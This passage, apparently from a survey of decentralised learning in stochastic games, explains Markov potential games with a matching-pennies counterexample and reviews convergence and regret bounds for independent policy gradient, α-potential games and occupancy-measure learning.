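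This argument works for every ε ≥ 0, whereas the later theorem for general games without states covers only exact best replies. A positive ε lets agents choose from a finite grid of randomised policies, as in regret testing. Yongacoglu and colleagues combine this grid with exploration phases and occasional random search, and prove that the agents reach an ε-equilibrium with high probability in every symmetric stochastic game. The search space grows rapidly with the number of states, which is a serious limitation. With two actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, an agent has 121 policies if there are two states and about 26 billion if there are ten.

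### Markov potential games

A stochastic game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that, from every starting state x, an agent that changes only its own policy changes its value by exactly as much as Φ:

V_i(π′_i, π_−i; x) − V_i(π_i, π_−i; x) = Φ(π′_i, π_−i; x) − Φ(π_i, π_−i; x)

It is not enough for the game in each state to have a potential. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails in a starting state, where neither receives anything. If the coins match, the next state is M, where agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 0. Otherwise, the next state is D, where agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 1. Actions in M and D have no effect, and play returns to the start. In all three states, no action changes anyone's immediate payoff, so a constant function is an exact potential for each state's game.

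But the stochastic game as a whole is matching pennies, which has no exact potential. With β = 0.8, the value from the starting state is 0.8/(1 − 0.64) = 2.22 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The agents prefer different next states, and the immediate payoffs do not show this conflict.

If the agents' actions cannot affect the state, a change of policy does not change the probabilities of future states, so the discounted sum of the separate states' potentials serves as the potential Φ for the whole game. Teams are Markov potential games even when actions affect the state, because the agents' common value is itself a potential.

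In independent policy gradient, each agent has a randomised policy and repeatedly adjusts its probabilities by a small step in the direction that raises its own value. In a Markov potential game, each agent's adjustment also raises Φ, so all the agents are increasing the same function. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reviews the resulting guarantees. Fox and colleagues proved that a variant with constant step sizes converges to an equilibrium. Ding and colleagues proved that agents with exact gradients need on the order of 1/ε² updates to come within ε of an equilibrium. Without a potential function, the method can fail even when it starts close to an equilibrium, as Mazumdar and colleagues showed for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

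Agents that see only their own payoffs have to estimate the gradients. Maheshwari and colleagues proved that such agents can still converge in Markov potential games if their Q-estimates change faster than their policies, but did not bound how long convergence takes.

### Approximate potentials and a single run of play

Etesami gives such bounds for a wider class, Markov α-potential games, in which the change in an agent's value may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. In the coin game, α must be at least 2.22, because the moving agent gains 2.22 at every step around the loop of four pairs of choices, while the changes in Φ sum to zero. If the agents' rewards are instead nearly identical, with agent 1 getting 1.01 in M and 0 in D and agent 2 getting 1 in M and 0.01 in D, then α is at most 0.022.

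The bounds apply to the Nash gap, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy, averaged over a run of T stages. If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the average gap shrinks as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. If they update after every stage, using one payoff and changing their policy only in the state they have just visited, the average gap shrinks as T^(−2/15). Reducing this part of the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many stages in the first case and about 32 million times as many in the second.

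Both bounds also contain terms that do not shrink with T, which depend on α, on any lasting bias in the agents' estimates, and on how much one agent's action can change the probabilities of the next state. This influence is as large as possible in the coin game, where either agent's switch reverses the next state. The bounds are therefore most useful in systems with many agents who each have little influence, such as traffic. Etesami applies them to congestion games in which each resource has its own changing state, and to assigning jobs to machines. In games where Φ is a discounted sum of state potentials, α adds only one term of size α to the gap.

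*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, also by Etesami (2026), does not require a potential function. Each agent has a local state that only its own actions affect, but its payoff may depend on everyone's states and actions. Robots that move independently but get in one another's way are an example. An agent sees only its own state, action and payoff, and does not know the probabilities with which its state changes.

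Each agent adjusts its occupancy measure rather than a policy. The occupancy measure is the long-run share of time the agent spends in each combination of local state and action. If the other agents' occupancy measures are fixed, an agent's average payoff is linear in its own occupancy measure, which makes small improvement steps easy to analyse. The agent must also learn which occupancy measures are possible, so it keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities. It revises this set only when its number of visits to some state-action pair reaches the next power of two. The agents do not need common phases or signals.

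With high probability, each agent's average regret over T stages against every fixed policy shrinks as T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many stages. The bound depends on the size of each agent's local problem. For ten robots with 20 positions each, that is 20 states per robot, whereas the joint state space has about 10^13 states.

This faster rate applies to a weaker target, because low regret brings the long-run frequencies of play only to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general for these games. Etesami proves that the agents' policies converge to one if the game also satisfies a stability condition, under which improvement steps point towards the equilibrium from everywhere, but this result does not include a convergence rate.
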